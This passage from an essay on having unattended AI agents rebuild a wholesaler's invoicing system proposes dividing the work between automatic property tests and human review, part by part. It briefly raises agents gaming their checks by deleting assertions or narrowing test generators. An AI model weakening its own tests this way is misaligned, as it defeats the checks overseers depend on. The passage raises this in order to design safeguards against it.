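Suppose the wholesaler asks agents to replace its invoicing system, and they work unattended between releases. Osmani's sample instructions forbid an agent to touch billing, which would rule out nearly the whole job. But a machine can check some parts of an invoicing system much better than others, so a finer division is possible.

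| Part | Automatic checks | What a person does for each change |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, tax and ledger | Properties, comparison with the old system | Nothing |
| Saving and exporting invoices | Round trips | Nothing |
| Reminders | Properties based on the payment terms | The clerk looks at sample letters |
| Refunds for part of an order | Refunds never exceed payments | The manager judges worked examples |
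| Invoice layout | All required details appear | Somebody looks at the page |
| Taking payments | Stateful tests, a clone of the card service | A programmer reads the code |
| Access to invoices | Each customer sees only their own | A programmer reads the code |
| Converting stored data | Counts and balances stay the same | A programmer reads the code |

Property tests alone can check the first two parts, but only after people have settled a few questions, such as how to round tax. Three lines at 33p with 20% tax come to 21p in tax if the program rounds each line, and 20p if it rounds the total. An accountant has to choose, and should also approve the table of tax rates. After that, the tests can check each change without human help, as long as the agents can't edit the tests.

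The hard part of reminders, refunds and layout is knowing what the business wants, so reading the code would add little. The clerk and the manager need to see sample reminder letters and refund amounts, including awkward cases. TiCoder's method of looking for disagreements between candidate programs could supply some of those cases. New versions can then go to a few customers before the rest.

Property-based tests also suit payments, access control and data conversion, but the first mistake there may be expensive or impossible to undo. The payment tests also depend on a clone that may treat repeated requests differently from the real card service. A programmer should therefore read this code before release. A programmer should also read any change to the tests or generators for the rest of the system, because deleting an assertion or narrowing a generator could disable checks that everyone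 else relies on.

A part can move to a different row as people learn more. When the clerk finds the letter to the hospital, the wholesaler can record 60 days in a table of payment terms and add this test:

```python
@given(unpaid_invoices(), st.dates())
def test_reminders_follow_terms(invoice, today):
    due = invoice.date + terms[invoice.customer]
    assert reminder_due(invoice, today) == (today > due)
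```

After that, a machine can check the timing of every reminder, and the clerk only has to look at the wording and keep the table up to date.
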